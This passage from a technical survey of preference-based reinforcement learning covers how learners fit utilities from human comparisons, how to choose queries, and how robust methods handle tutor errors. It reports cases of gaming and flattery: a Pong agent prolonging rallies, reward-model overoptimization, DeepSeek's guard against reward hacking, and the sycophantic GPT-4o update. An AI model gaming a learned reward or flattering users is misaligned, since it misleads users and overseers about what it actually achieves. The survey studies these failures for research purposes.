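
where V*(s) is the value of acting as well as possible from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and acting as well as possible afterwards. Regan and Boutilier also measure regret as a loss compared with the best policy, but they apply it to whole policies.

In the two-state example with m = 0.9, a steady step earns 0.9 and has no regret. A risky step earns 1, but its value is 1.675 and the best available value is 1.8, so its regret is 0.125. A tutor who adds up rewards therefore prefers the clip with the risky step, while one who judges by regret prefers the clip with the steady step.

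When Knox and colleagues asked people to compare short stretches of driving in a simulated delivery task, regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did. The *Enduro* result is consistent with this, because people gave credit for progress before it earned any points. But people can only judge by regret if they know roughly what the best behaviour would be, which is easy in a small delivery task but much harder with an unfamiliar robot or drug.

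A learner that wrongly assumes the tutor judges by summed rewards may still find the right policy. Suppose m = 0.75, so that the risky policy is best. A tutor who judges by regret gives risky steps a score of 0 and steady steps −0.05, so the learner correctly chooses the risky policy. Steps in state 2 also score 0, because the only action there can't be a mistake. The fitted utility therefore doesn't show that state 2 is bad.

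This causes trouble if the environment changes. If the risky action later leads to state 2 nine times out of ten, the risky policy is worth only 1.38, compared with 1.5 for the steady one. The learner will keep taking risks because its utility function still assigns them higher utility. Fitting a utility under the regret model avoids this, but the learner must recalculate the best values every time it changes the utilities, which takes a lot of computation in large tasks.

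The objection is much weaker for language models that give one complete answer per prompt. An answer's regret is the best possible utility for that prompt minus the answer's own utility. The best possible utility is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, so comparing them by regret or by utility gives the same result.

### Exploiting the fitted utility

Fitting a utility function spares the designer from writing a reward, but the learner can exploit errors in the fitted function just as it can in a hand-written one. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In *Pong*, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same rally going almost forever. The utility function captured only part of the game because it had been fitted only to early clips.

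The two-state example shows why optimization leads the learner to such errors. Suppose m = 0.9 and the early clips contain only steps in state 1. The learner correctly learns that a risky step is worth 1 and a steady one 0.9, but it has no evidence about state 2 and estimates 0.95. It then values the risky policy at 1.98 and the steady one at 1.8, so it chooses the risky policy, which is really worth 1.6. An estimate that was too low would have kept the learner out of state 2 and done no harm. Optimizing a policy therefore tends to lead it towards whatever the utility function overrates.

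Asking for comparisons throughout training is the most direct remedy. Once the learner starts taking risks, its clips include state 2, the tutor rejects them, and the fitted utility falls. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy is learning. Direct preference optimization usually relies on a fixed set of comparisons, so it lacks this correction unless developers collect new comparisons of the trained model's answers.

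In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem in language models. They used one large reward model as the tutor and fitted smaller ones to its answers. As they trained a policy against a fitted model, its score from that model kept rising, but its score from the tutor rose and then fell. Stopping early or penalizing distance from the reference model limits this decline, but also limits how much the policy can improve. DeepSeek made a similar compromise with *DeepSeek-R1*, using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

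None of these measures helps if the tutor also likes the flawed behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. More ratings of the same kind would not have corrected the problem, because users sometimes prefer the flattering answer.

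## Which comparisons to ask for, and how many are needed

A learner with a fitted utility function can run thousands of trials between questions to the tutor, but the tutor will compare only a limited number of trajectories. The learner therefore has to decide which trajectories to generate and which of them to show the tutor.

### Exploring the environment and the preferences

At the start, the learner knows neither what its actions do nor what the tutor wants. It can find out what its actions do by trying them and recording the results, but it has to interrupt the tutor to ask about preferences. Wirth and colleagues add that the learner gets information about the environment from a trajectory even if nobody judges it, so it can record far more trajectories than it asks about. Many of the algorithms they surveyed ignore the extra human effort that questions require.

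Trials aren't always easy to run, though. A robot learning to hand over bottles needs a person to take each one. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) assume that a trial is as burdensome as a question, so they judge the learner by everything it does while learning, not just by its final policy.

### Generating trajectories

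Most methods in the survey explore without a particular aim. Their designers assume that some randomness in the policy will produce enough variety to learn about both the environment and the preferences. This assumption can fail once the policy is nearly deterministic. If a learner in the two-state example takes the steady action 95% of the time, two five-step clips from state 1 will be identical about 60% of the time, and comparing identical clips gives no information about the preferences.

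Directed exploration looks for trajectories that would reduce the learner's uncertainty. According to Wirth and colleagues, it usually works better when the policy has few parameters, but it doesn't scale well. Other methods explore the environment and the expert's preferences separately. In their robot-swarm work, for example, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag vary the policy to explore the environment and use a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour to explore the expert's preferences.

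The tutor can also guide the exploration. In a method by Zucker and colleagues, a person can pick any state the planner has visited and add preferences about it. In a method by Jain and colleagues, a user corrects a robot arm's path, and the corrected path counts as better than the original. A correction shows the robot a good path it might not have found by itself, but the tutor has to know what a better path looks like.

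### Choosing when to ask and what to compare

The simplest approach is to ask about every pair, but ten trajectories make 45 pairs, so this quickly becomes too much work for a person. Many methods instead compare each new trajectory with the best one so far. This takes one question per new trajectory but requires all trajectories to start in the same state. The kernel method of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann chooses the trajectory with the highest expected utility from the newly recorded ones and compares it with the best so far.

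A learner can fully optimize its policy for the current utility function before it asks the next question. This saves questions but wastes trials, because the early utility function is usually wrong and the learner may spend a long time perfecting bad behaviour. Most later methods stop optimizing early and ask sooner. Interactive value iteration, however, benefits from delaying its questions because it is given the transition probabilities, so waiting uses computation but no trials.

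### Three selection criteria

One common criterion for choosing comparisons is disagreement. In Wilson and colleagues' method, the learner draws two policies from its current beliefs and estimates the average distance between their trajectories from the same state. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the learner asks the tutor to compare one trajectory from each policy.

Christiano and colleagues apply a similar idea to utilities. They fit several utility functions, each to a random sample of the answers, and favour pairs on which the functions disagree. If function k gives a probability Pₖ that the tutor prefers the first clip, and P̄ is the average of these probabilities, we can measure the disagreement by the variance,

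D = average over k of (Pₖ − P̄)².

Wilson and colleagues' other criterion is the expected change in belief. For each possible answer y, the learner works out how its beliefs would change, and weights the change by the probability of that answer:

H = Σ P(y) · Σ | p(θ | data, y) − p(θ | data) |.

The outer sum runs over the two answers and the inner one over the possible policies θ. The same formula works for beliefs about utility functions.

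Akrour et al. use the expected utility of selection in their APRIL algorithm. It measures how good the preferred trajectory is likely to be after the tutor has compared a new trajectory τ with the best one so far, τ*:

EUS = P(τ wins) · E[ U(τ) | τ wins ] + P(τ* wins) · E[ U(τ*) | τ* wins ].

If the tutor makes no mistakes, this is the larger of the two utilities, averaged over all the utility functions the learner considers possible.

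To compare the criteria, suppose the learner in the two-state example considers four utility functions equally likely, with the middle reward worth m = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. As before, a steady step is worth m, a risky step is worth 1 and a step in state 2 is worth 0. The learner can ask about four pairs of five-step clips. The table uses precision c = 2 for the disagreement and the change in belief. The values for the expected utility of selection assume that the tutor makes no errors and that the second clip is the best so far.

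| Pair | Utilities | Disagreement | Change in belief | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: five steady steps; four risky and one in state 2 | 5m and 4 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 4.13 |
| B: five steady steps; three risky and two in state 2 | 5m and 3 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 3.50 |
| C: four risky steps and one in state 2, in two different orders | 4 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| D: five risky steps; three risky and two in state 2 | 5 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

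Asking about pair C teaches the learner nothing, because its clips are equally good under every utility function. A learner that asked whenever it couldn't predict the answer would still ask about this pair, since the tutor is equally likely to pick either clip. The confidence test in interactive Q-learning has this weakness. Choosing pairs by disagreement or by the change in belief avoids it, because all four functions give the same probability of 50%.

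Under both criteria, the learner asks about pair B, whose answer separates the two lower values of m from the two higher ones. But the steady policy is better only if m is above 0.8. If the tutor prefers the steady clip in pair B, m could still be 0.7 or 0.9, and the two policies are equally good on average. Pair A is the better question because its answer separates 0.9 from the other three values. A learner that chooses questions only by how much it will find out can waste them on details that don't affect the choice of policy.

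The expected utility of selection ranks pair A above pair B, but it ranks pair D highest, even though every utility function already predicts that five risky steps will win. Pair D scores high because one of its clips is excellent, though only by luck. Akrour et al. reduce this problem by averaging the score over several trajectories of each candidate policy. With enough trajectories, pair D's score falls to about 3.6.

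Wilson and colleagues' distance measure can also be large when two runs differ only by chance. Two ten-step runs of the same risky policy from state 1 are in different states at about four steps on average. If each of these steps adds 1 to the distance, the total is well above the threshold of about 1.6 in their experiments. The learner could then select two runs of the same policy for comparison.

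In *Human-in-the-loop* (2022), the learner first narrows its policies to those that are nearly optimal with high probability, then runs the pair it would learn the most from. This avoids questions about clearly bad policies, but finding such a pair can take an impractical amount of computation.

None of these criteria helps if all the fitted functions make the same mistake. For example, if they all overrate state 2 by a similar amount, there is no disagreement for the tutor to resolve.

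### Does careful selection beat random choice?

The benefit of choosing comparisons carefully varies a great deal between tasks. On the car task, Wilson and colleagues needed a tenth as many questions when they chose them by the expected change in belief. Many policies for the car behave almost identically, so random pairs were often hard to tell apart, and later pairs resembled earlier ones. Careful selection also helped considerably with balancing a pole on a cart.

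But on the two-part arm and the bicycle, it did only slightly better than random choice. Random choice already needed so few questions on the arm that there was little room to improve. On the bicycle, good and bad policies were easy to tell apart because every clip started close to upright. The change in belief did slightly better than disagreement on every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as long to compute.

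The tenfold saving on the car task probably overstates the benefit of choosing pairs well. The random method drew its policies from the learner's initial beliefs throughout, so it never used the tutor's answers to generate better trajectories. A fairer test would draw random pairs from the learner's current beliefs.

Akrour et al. tested their criterion on an artificial problem: finding the best of 1,000 random points under a hidden utility function. The criterion did well, but it lost its advantage over random choice as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100. This may be partly because APRIL only approximates the criterion, which is impractical to compute exactly. It replaces the average over all possible utility functions with two fits, one that assumes the new trajectory wins and one that assumes it loses, and this approximation gets worse in higher dimensions.

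Akrour et al. then tried APRIL on the car and on a twelve-month version of the cancer simulation. After about 15 comparisons, it matched inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function from an expert's demonstration. This is impressive, since the answer to a comparison contains far less information than a demonstration. But they didn't run APRIL with randomly chosen comparisons on these tasks, so the results don't show how much the criterion contributed.

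The evidence for careful selection is even weaker with deep networks. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement gave worse results on some tasks than choosing them at random. Careful selection seems most useful when random pairs are mostly uninformative, and a designer can sometimes fix that more easily by choosing better starting states.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

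These experiments don't show how many questions a new task will need. Several researchers have proved guarantees, but only under strong assumptions about the tutor.

In Novoseller and colleagues' method, the learner keeps separate probability distributions over the transition probabilities and the utility of each step. In every round, it draws two complete models from these distributions, works out the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks which trajectory is better. The learner needs no separate criterion for choosing comparisons. The two policies tend to differ while it is uncertain, and both should approach the best policy as it learns more.

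Their proof assumes that a trajectory's utility is the sum of the utilities of its steps, and that the tutor's probability of picking the better trajectory rises linearly with the difference in utility, rather than along an S-shaped curve. According to Abdelkareem and colleagues, the learner's total loss compared with the best policy then grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds double the total loss and halve the average loss per round. But this rate holds only in the long run, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that the time needed to reach it could grow exponentially with the length of a trajectory.

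Xu and colleagues proved bounds that hold after a finite number of comparisons. They assume that if one policy is better than another from some state, a random trajectory of the better policy wins more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. This can fail if the tutor never errs. For example, suppose one policy earns 1 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first policy is ten times better on average but wins only 10% of the comparisons. The assumption is more likely to hold with a tutor who errs more often when the two trajectories' rewards are closer.

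The learner works backwards from the last step. In each state, it compares trajectories that begin with different actions and then follow the policy it has already learned for the later steps. A dueling bandit algorithm, a standard method for finding the best of several options from noisy pairwise comparisons, chooses which actions to compare. Without a simulator, the learner can't start in the state it needs to test, so it uses an artificial reward for reaching that state. This lets it explore without help from the tutor.

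Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps in a trajectory, total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the final policy may be worse than the best one by at most ε. Leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks, the bounds are:

| Version | Comparisons | Steps in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| With a simulator | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| Without one, saving comparisons | H²SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε³ |
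| Without one, saving steps | HS²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² |

These versions also require some consistency from the tutor. For example, a comparison between the best and the worst of three policies must be at least as clear as a comparison between either of them and the middle one.

Without a simulator, a designer can therefore ask the tutor for fewer comparisons by running more trials, or run fewer trials by asking for more comparisons. If the tutor's time is scarcer, the version that uses fewer comparisons is the better choice. In the worst case, any method needs at least about SA/ε² comparisons, so this version is within a factor of about H² of the minimum.

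Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, showed that a learner can often use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and add a program that supplies the missing rewards. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Whenever the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory, the program does the following:

1. It checks how much better the trajectory is than a fixed reference trajectory under every utility function that is still plausible. If they nearly agree, it returns that difference without asking the tutor.
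2. Otherwise, it asks the tutor to compare the two trajectories many times, and converts the share of wins into a difference in utility.
3. It discards the utility functions that don't fit the result.

The number of trials is the same as with numeric rewards. The number of questions is at most about

d² / (α² · g²),

where d measures the complexity of the possible utility functions, α is the smallest slope of the curve that links utility differences to the tutor's answers, and g is the largest error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. The bound doesn't grow with the number of trajectories, because the program stops asking once it knows the utilities well enough. Wang and colleagues also give a specialized algorithm whose bound rises more slowly with d. However, it asks a question in every round, so the total also depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

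A small slope α can make the bound very large. Under the Bradley–Terry model with c = 1, α is about 0.2 if utilities differ by at most 1, and 1/α² is about 26. If whole trajectories can differ by 10, the curve is almost flat at its ends, and 1/α² is nearly 500 million. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for comparisons of single steps than for comparisons of long trajectories.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the curve. They prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the learner doesn't know it, or if the tutor never errs. In a one-step version of the two-state example, suppose the steady action always earns the middle reward, while the risky action earns the best reward 80% of the time and the worst otherwise. An error-free tutor ranks the three rewards in the same order whether m is 0.5 or 0.9, so the learner can't tell which action is better,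 however many answers it gets. The learner can infer the spacing from a tutor's mistakes, but only if it knows how they depend on differences in utility. If the curve is unknown, the same frequencies could come from m = 0.6 or m = 0.9.

The repeated questions are another weak point, because the proof treats the answers as independent, but a person who sees the same two trajectories again will probably repeat the first answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their extension to rankings, which asks a tutor to rank several copies of the same two trajectories at once.

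### How the bounds compare with practice

Xu and colleagues also tested their method on a 4 × 4 grid, where the learner moves right or down from one corner to the opposite one and three squares hold a reward of 1/3. This gives S = 16, A = 2 and H = 6. The table shows what the formulas give if the policy may lose at most a tenth of the largest possible total, again without constants and logarithms:

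| Source | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Minimum for any method in the worst case | 3,200 |
| Xu and colleagues, saving comparisons | 115,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, saving steps | 307,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, comparing single steps with α = 0.2 | 2.6 million |
| Xu and colleagues' experiment | at most 60 |

In the experiment, the learner had at most eight trajectories per non-final square, or 120 in total. Each comparison used two of them. With a nearly error-free simulated tutor, the learner almost always found the best policy. It also outperformed the method of Novoseller and colleagues and an earlier one by Wirth and Fürnkranz, both of which explored almost at random.

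The bounds are so much higher mainly because they cover the hardest arrangement of rewards, in which good and bad actions are almost equally valuable. In the grid, the totals of any two policies are either equal or at least 1/3 apart, so the learner doesn't need an accuracy of 0.1. Allowing an error of 1/3 instead would divide every bound in the table by about 11.

Counting states also makes little sense when a utility function can generalize from one state to another. The kernel method needed only dozens of comparisons and the deep networks hundreds or thousands, although their tasks have far too many states to treat separately. The number of features in the utility function and the noise in the answers matter more. Even a utility function with few features can still need many comparisons. Wirth and colleagues report that a chess program with only 15 features in its utility function needed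 2.12 million preferences for its best results. Its preferences came from annotated games, so the program couldn't choose which positions the annotators compared.

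## When the tutor is wrong

The number of comparisons a learner needs also depends on the kind of mistakes the tutor makes. The Bradley–Terry model, which the 2013 algorithm of Weng and colleagues uses, assumes that the tutor errs in only one way, by picking the worse option more often when the two are close in value. People also press the wrong button, forget how a clip began, or judge by something other than the task. A defence against one of these mistakes may do nothing about another, or make it worse.

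### Kinds of error

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines six simulated tutors so that researchers can test a learner against one kind of tutor behaviour at a time. Every tutor has access to the true reward of each clip.

| Tutor | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | follows the Bradley–Terry model with c = 1 |
| Mistake | answers like the oracle, but reverses 10% of its answers at random |
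| Myopic | gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |
| Skip | declines to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | calls the clips equal if their totals are close |

The myopic tutor judges a clip mostly by how it ends. In a clip of 50 steps, the first step has less than 1% of the weight of the last. In the two-state example, this tutor prefers a clip that passes through state 2 early to one that passes through it late, even if both contain the same steps.

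The benchmark leaves out tutors with a consistent bias, such as always preferring the faster robot, and groups of tutors who disagree because they want different things.

Lee and colleagues tested two learners on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One was a version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 deep-network method, and the other was PEBBLE, the later method that rescores past experience. Both did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, allowing skips or ties worked even better than Oracle, possibly because an oracle that must always choose makes tiny differences look like clear ones.

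*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports PEBBLE's scores with most of these tutors. The walking scores are out of 1,000, and the robot-arm scores are success rates.

| Tutor | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake, 10% | 749 | – | 93% | – |
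| Mistake, 30% | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

The differences between the first four rows for Hammer mean little, because the success rate varied widely between runs. Random slips clearly did the most harm. At a slip rate of 30%, PEBBLE's score on Walker fell by half, although the algorithm received twice as many answers as at 10%.

Stoc causes trouble even though it follows the Bradley–Terry model that both learners assume, because its answers can be uninformative. If two clips differ by 0.5, this tutor picks the worse one 38% of the time, so the learner needs many such answers to find out which is better.

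### What slips do to the fitted utilities

Suppose a tutor would prefer option A with probability p, but accidentally reverses a fraction e of all answers. The recorded answer favours A if the tutor preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did. The probability of this is

q = (1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)·p.

If the tutor reverses a preference with probability e = 0.2, a true preference probability of 0.90 appears as 0.74. A learner that does not account for these slips estimates a utility gap of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 instead of the true ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20.

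The order within the pair survives. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)·(p − ½),

so q is on the same side of one half as p whenever e is below one half. The learner still finds the better option, but it needs more answers. By the Hoeffding bound used to race policies against each other, the number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 for 10% slips, 6.25 for 30% and 25 for 40%. Going from 10% to 30% therefore takes four times as many answers, so it is no surprise that twice as many weren't enough for PEBBLE.

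A worse problem is that large gaps shrink more than small ones. With e = 0.2:

| True gap | Gap the learner fits | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 2.2 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 4 | 1.32 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.39 | 17% |

No utility gap can appear larger than ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, however obvious the better option is. This limit matters when the learner adds up utilities along a trajectory, because the total depends on their relative sizes, but not when it only has to rank the options.

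In the two-state example with m = 0.85, the steady policy is better. When a tutor with precision c = 4 compares single steps, the risky step leads the steady one by 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 and leads the step in state 2 by 4. If the tutor slips 20% of the time, the learner estimates these gaps as 0.35 and 1.32. This places the steady step 27% of the way down from the best reward to the worst, so the learner estimates m as 0.73. Because this is below 0.8, the learner chooses the risky policy, even though it has ranked all three steps correctly. Collecting more answers makes the learner more certain of this estimate but doesn't correct it.

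If the tutor also compares the steady step with the step in state 2, that gap appears as 1.27. But 0.35 and 1.27 add up to 1.62, not 1.32, so no set of utilities fits all three comparisons. If all three are equally common, the best compromise is m = 0.81, which is barely enough to choose the right policy.

### Putting the error rate into the fit

The simplest remedy is to use the formula for q when fitting the utilities. The learner then maximizes the sum of

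ln( e + (1 − 2e)·S(d) )

over all answers, where S is the S-shaped curve and d is the fitted utility of the preferred option minus that of the other. With e = 0.2, an observed share of 0.74 leads back to p = (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, and the learner recovers m = 0.85. Christiano and colleagues used a correction of this sort when they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

The correction depends on the right value of e. If the learner assumes 0.1 when the true value is 0.2, it corrects too little and fits a gap of 1.39. If it assumes 0.3, p would have to be 1.1, which is impossible, so the fitted gap grows without limit. The learner can estimate e from very easy questions, where the share of wrong answers levels off at e instead of falling to zero. But a learner that asks only about uncertain pairs sees few such questions.

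Label smoothing looks similar but has the opposite effect. It replaces each answer with a softer one, such as 95% for the preferred clip and 5% for the other. An observed share of 0.74 then becomes 0.72, and the fitted gap shrinks further, from 1.05 to 0.93. Lee and colleagues found that smoothing hardly helped. Cheng and colleagues measured 425 on Walker with smoothing and 431 without it when 30% of answers were slips.

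Other methods model errors in individual answers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) gives each answer a correction term, with a penalty proportional to its size. Most terms stay at zero, and the rest account for answers that don't fit the utilities. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) drops a fixed share of the answers, chosen to make the remaining ones as likely as possible.

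Dropping answers can also do damage. Suppose seven of ten answers to the same question favour the steady policy, and the learner drops the two that fit worst. Seven of the remaining eight then favour it, and the fitted gap rises from 0.85 to 1.95. The larger gap is reasonable if the contrary answers were slips, but if they were honest answers to a difficult question, the learner has discarded evidence that the options were close.

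### Filtering and relabelling suspect answers

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, adds a filter to PEBBLE. At each update of the utility function, it handles the recorded answers as follows:

1. It calculates how surprising each answer is, as −ln P, where P is the probability that the current utilities give to that answer.
2. It trains on the answers whose surprise is below a moving threshold.
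3. It reverses any answer whose surprise exceeds 6.9, which means that P was below 0.1%, and trains on the reversed version.
4. It ignores the rest for now.

If the utilities give every correct answer a probability of at least 90%, they give every reversed answer at most 10%, so a threshold can separate the two groups. RIME's threshold is more lenient early in training and when the amount of surprise varies a lot, because new behaviour can make correct answers look surprising too. Before the first question, RIME trains the utility function to predict the bonus for unfamiliar states that guides PEBBLE's early exploration, so the filter doesn't have to start from random utilities.

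When 30% of the tutor's answers were wrong, RIME scored 741 on Walker, compared with PEBBLE's 431, and succeeded on Hammer 59% of the time, compared with 9%. A simpler method, which drops the most surprising answers up to a fixed share, scored 572 on Walker and succeeded on Hammer 38% of the time. It did almost as well as RIME on Quadruped (295 against 301) and Button Press (74% against 80%). However, the share it could drop was capped at 30%, the same as the true error rate.

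Even with filtering, learning takes more answers when the tutor is wrong more often. With 500 answers on Walker, RIME scored 909 when 10% of the answers were wrong, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. At 30%, doubling the number of answers to 1,000 raised the score to 741.

A filter can also reinforce its own mistakes. If the utilities are wrong about a correct answer, the filter discards the answer that would have corrected them. *TREND* (2025) reduces this risk by training three utility functions, each on answers to which another assigned high probability. It can also use expert demonstrations, which are separate from the suspect answers.

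Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, describe a learner that builds a common representation of the preferred clips and rewards behaviour for resembling it, instead of judging single answers. On standard sets of recorded robot data, its results were significantly better than those of the competing methods and changed less as the error rate rose.

Results from 2026 suggest that these defences still have limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) presents a method that learns the costs of unsafe behaviour from comparisons, and measures the distance between the learned and true cost distributions. On a navigation task, this distance was 16.8 with clean answers, 24.5 with 5% errors and 82.8 with 30% errors. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit went from 42.7 with clean answers to 79.6 with 30% errors, so the new method had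 lost its advantage. On a driving task, the two methods scored nearly the same at every error rate.

### Errors that gather on particular questions

Most of these tests spread the errors evenly over all questions. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, placed them where people seem more likely to err, such as on clips that look alike. The table gives RIME's score for making a simulated cheetah run:

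| Where the errors fall | 10% errors | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| On pairs with nearly equal fitted utilities | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| On pairs that are also similar in behaviour | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

The filter is unlikely to catch errors on close pairs. If the utilities give each clip about a 50% chance of being preferred, a wrong answer has a surprise of only 0.7, the same as a right one. Results varied between tasks, though. On Walker with 30% errors, RIME scored 498 when the errors fell on close pairs and 363 when they were random.

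The simulated tutor also makes more mistakes than a confused person would, because it always picks the wrong clip on the closest pairs. Someone who can't tell the clips apart would be right about half the time.

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE and two of its relatives, none of which has a filter. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the settings on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did worse than that on Cheetah but better on Walker and Quadruped.

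Programs that act as tutors seem to make clustered errors too. Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, to compare pictures of a pole balanced on a cart. The smallest model was wrong 46% of the time, mostly about similar pictures. The learner it taught scored −201, where zero is perfect, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. The middle-sized model was wrong only 7% of the time, but its learner did worse than with random errors, scoring −158 compared with −22. On a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm, even the largest model was wrong 30% of the time, and no learner solved the task.

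There is much less evidence from people. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students' answers disagreed with a reward that experts had written by hand nearly 40% of the time. With RIME, the robot still learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 answers, and it did significantly better than with PEBBLE.

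If those errors had been random, each answer would have carried about 0.03 bits of information, and all 100 together about three bits, enough to pick one of eight possibilities. That seems too little to teach a backflip, so the errors were probably concentrated on pairs of similar quality, or the experts' reward was a poor measure of what counts as a mistake.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It analyses people's judgements of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The judgements contradicted the task's reward in 60% of the comparisons in one data set and 55% in the other. The paper attributes its method's weak results there to the quality of the answers. But a tutor who guesses is wrong only half the time, so carelessness alone can't easily explain 60%. Perhaps people were judging the movements by a standard that the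 reward doesn't measure.

### Errors that the answers can't reveal

A learner can't detect a consistent bias by asking more questions. Suppose the steady action in the two-state example is worth 0.9, but the tutor finds it dull and always judges it as if it were worth 0.5. This tutor gives the same answers, with the same frequency, as an unbiased tutor for whom m is 0.5, but the steady policy is best in the first case and the risky one in the second. In general, a biased tutor compares U(X) + b(X) instead of U(X), where b is the bias, and the answers depend only on the sum.

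In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem for numeric rewards. A faulty sensor may report the highest possible reward in a state where the true reward is small, and the learner will then prefer that state. The researchers found that standard methods do badly even with strong simplifying assumptions and attempts to compensate for the corruption.

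Everitt and colleagues investigated two remedies. One is richer data, such as demonstrations, which can sometimes completely remove the effect of a systematic error. The other is to make the learner optimize less by adding randomness to its choices. Suppose a bias puts one worthless policy at the top of a list of 100. A learner that picks the top policy always gets the worthless one, but a learner that picks at random from the top ten gets it a tenth of the time. This works only if the bias has inflated few of the top ten policies, and it prevents the learner from always using the best policy.

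Extra information can also come from other tutors, from the results of following the tutor, or from the tutor's own behaviour.

### Comparing tutors with one another

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each tutor k a separate precision cₖ in the Bradley–Terry model and allows it to be negative. The learner fits the utilities and the precisions together. It follows tutors with a positive cₖ and ignores those with a cₖ near zero. It reverses the preferences of tutors with a negative cₖ, so a tutor who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right.

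Consistent errors are ambiguous here too, because reversing the sign of every utility and every precision leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With four tutors, the answers can't show whether one is reversed or the other three are. Hosseini and colleagues settle this by majority. They start every utility at zero and trust all tutors equally at first, so the first update moves in the direction most tutors favour.

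In 200 simulated runs with three reliable tutors and one reversed tutor, the learner always found the correct direction. With one reliable tutor and three reversed ones, it never did. When the learner started from large random utilities instead of zero, its success rate with three reliable tutors and one reversed tutor fell to 36%.

Hosseini and colleagues then trained policies with four simulated tutors who each judged different pairs of clips. One tutor always gave the opposite of the correct preference. When a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, RIME roughly half as often, and PEBBLE almost never. On Cheetah, their method scored about 800, and no other method scored more than 570. The gap was smaller when the fourth tutor answered at random instead, which is a fairer comparison because RIME wasn't designed for a tutor who is always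 wrong.

A variant of the learner gave each tutor a slip rate instead of a signed precision. On Walker, it levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for signed precision, and was less stable. A tutor who slips 20% of the time is never right more than 80% of the time, however easy the question. A tutor with low precision can do equally badly on a moderately hard question, but improves as the questions get easier. To tell the two apart, the learner needs each tutor's answers to both easy and hard questions.

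### Checking the tutor against results

A single level of trust per tutor is too coarse if the tutor is reliable in some situations and not in others. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, give the example of a person who doesn't know how far a robot arm can bend and so gives bad feedback only near its limits. They estimate trust separately for each state and action, in tasks where the environment also supplies a correct but infrequent reward, such as 100 points for finishing. They cite Everitt and colleagues to support the need for this outside check.

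The tutor calls each action good or bad. For praise, the trust is

( R − lowest ) / ( highest − lowest ),

where R is the highest total reward of any episode in which the learner took that action in that state and received that feedback. "Lowest" and "highest" refer to the smallest and largest of these records. For criticism, the trust is 1 minus this amount. The learner keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and ignores the rest.

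They tested this on a task of placing four objects in one bin and two in another, with correct feedback in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the states. They added the filter to three existing methods that need a level of trust set in advance. The filter did at least as well as most of the fixed levels in five of the six conditions for two of these methods, and in all six for the third.

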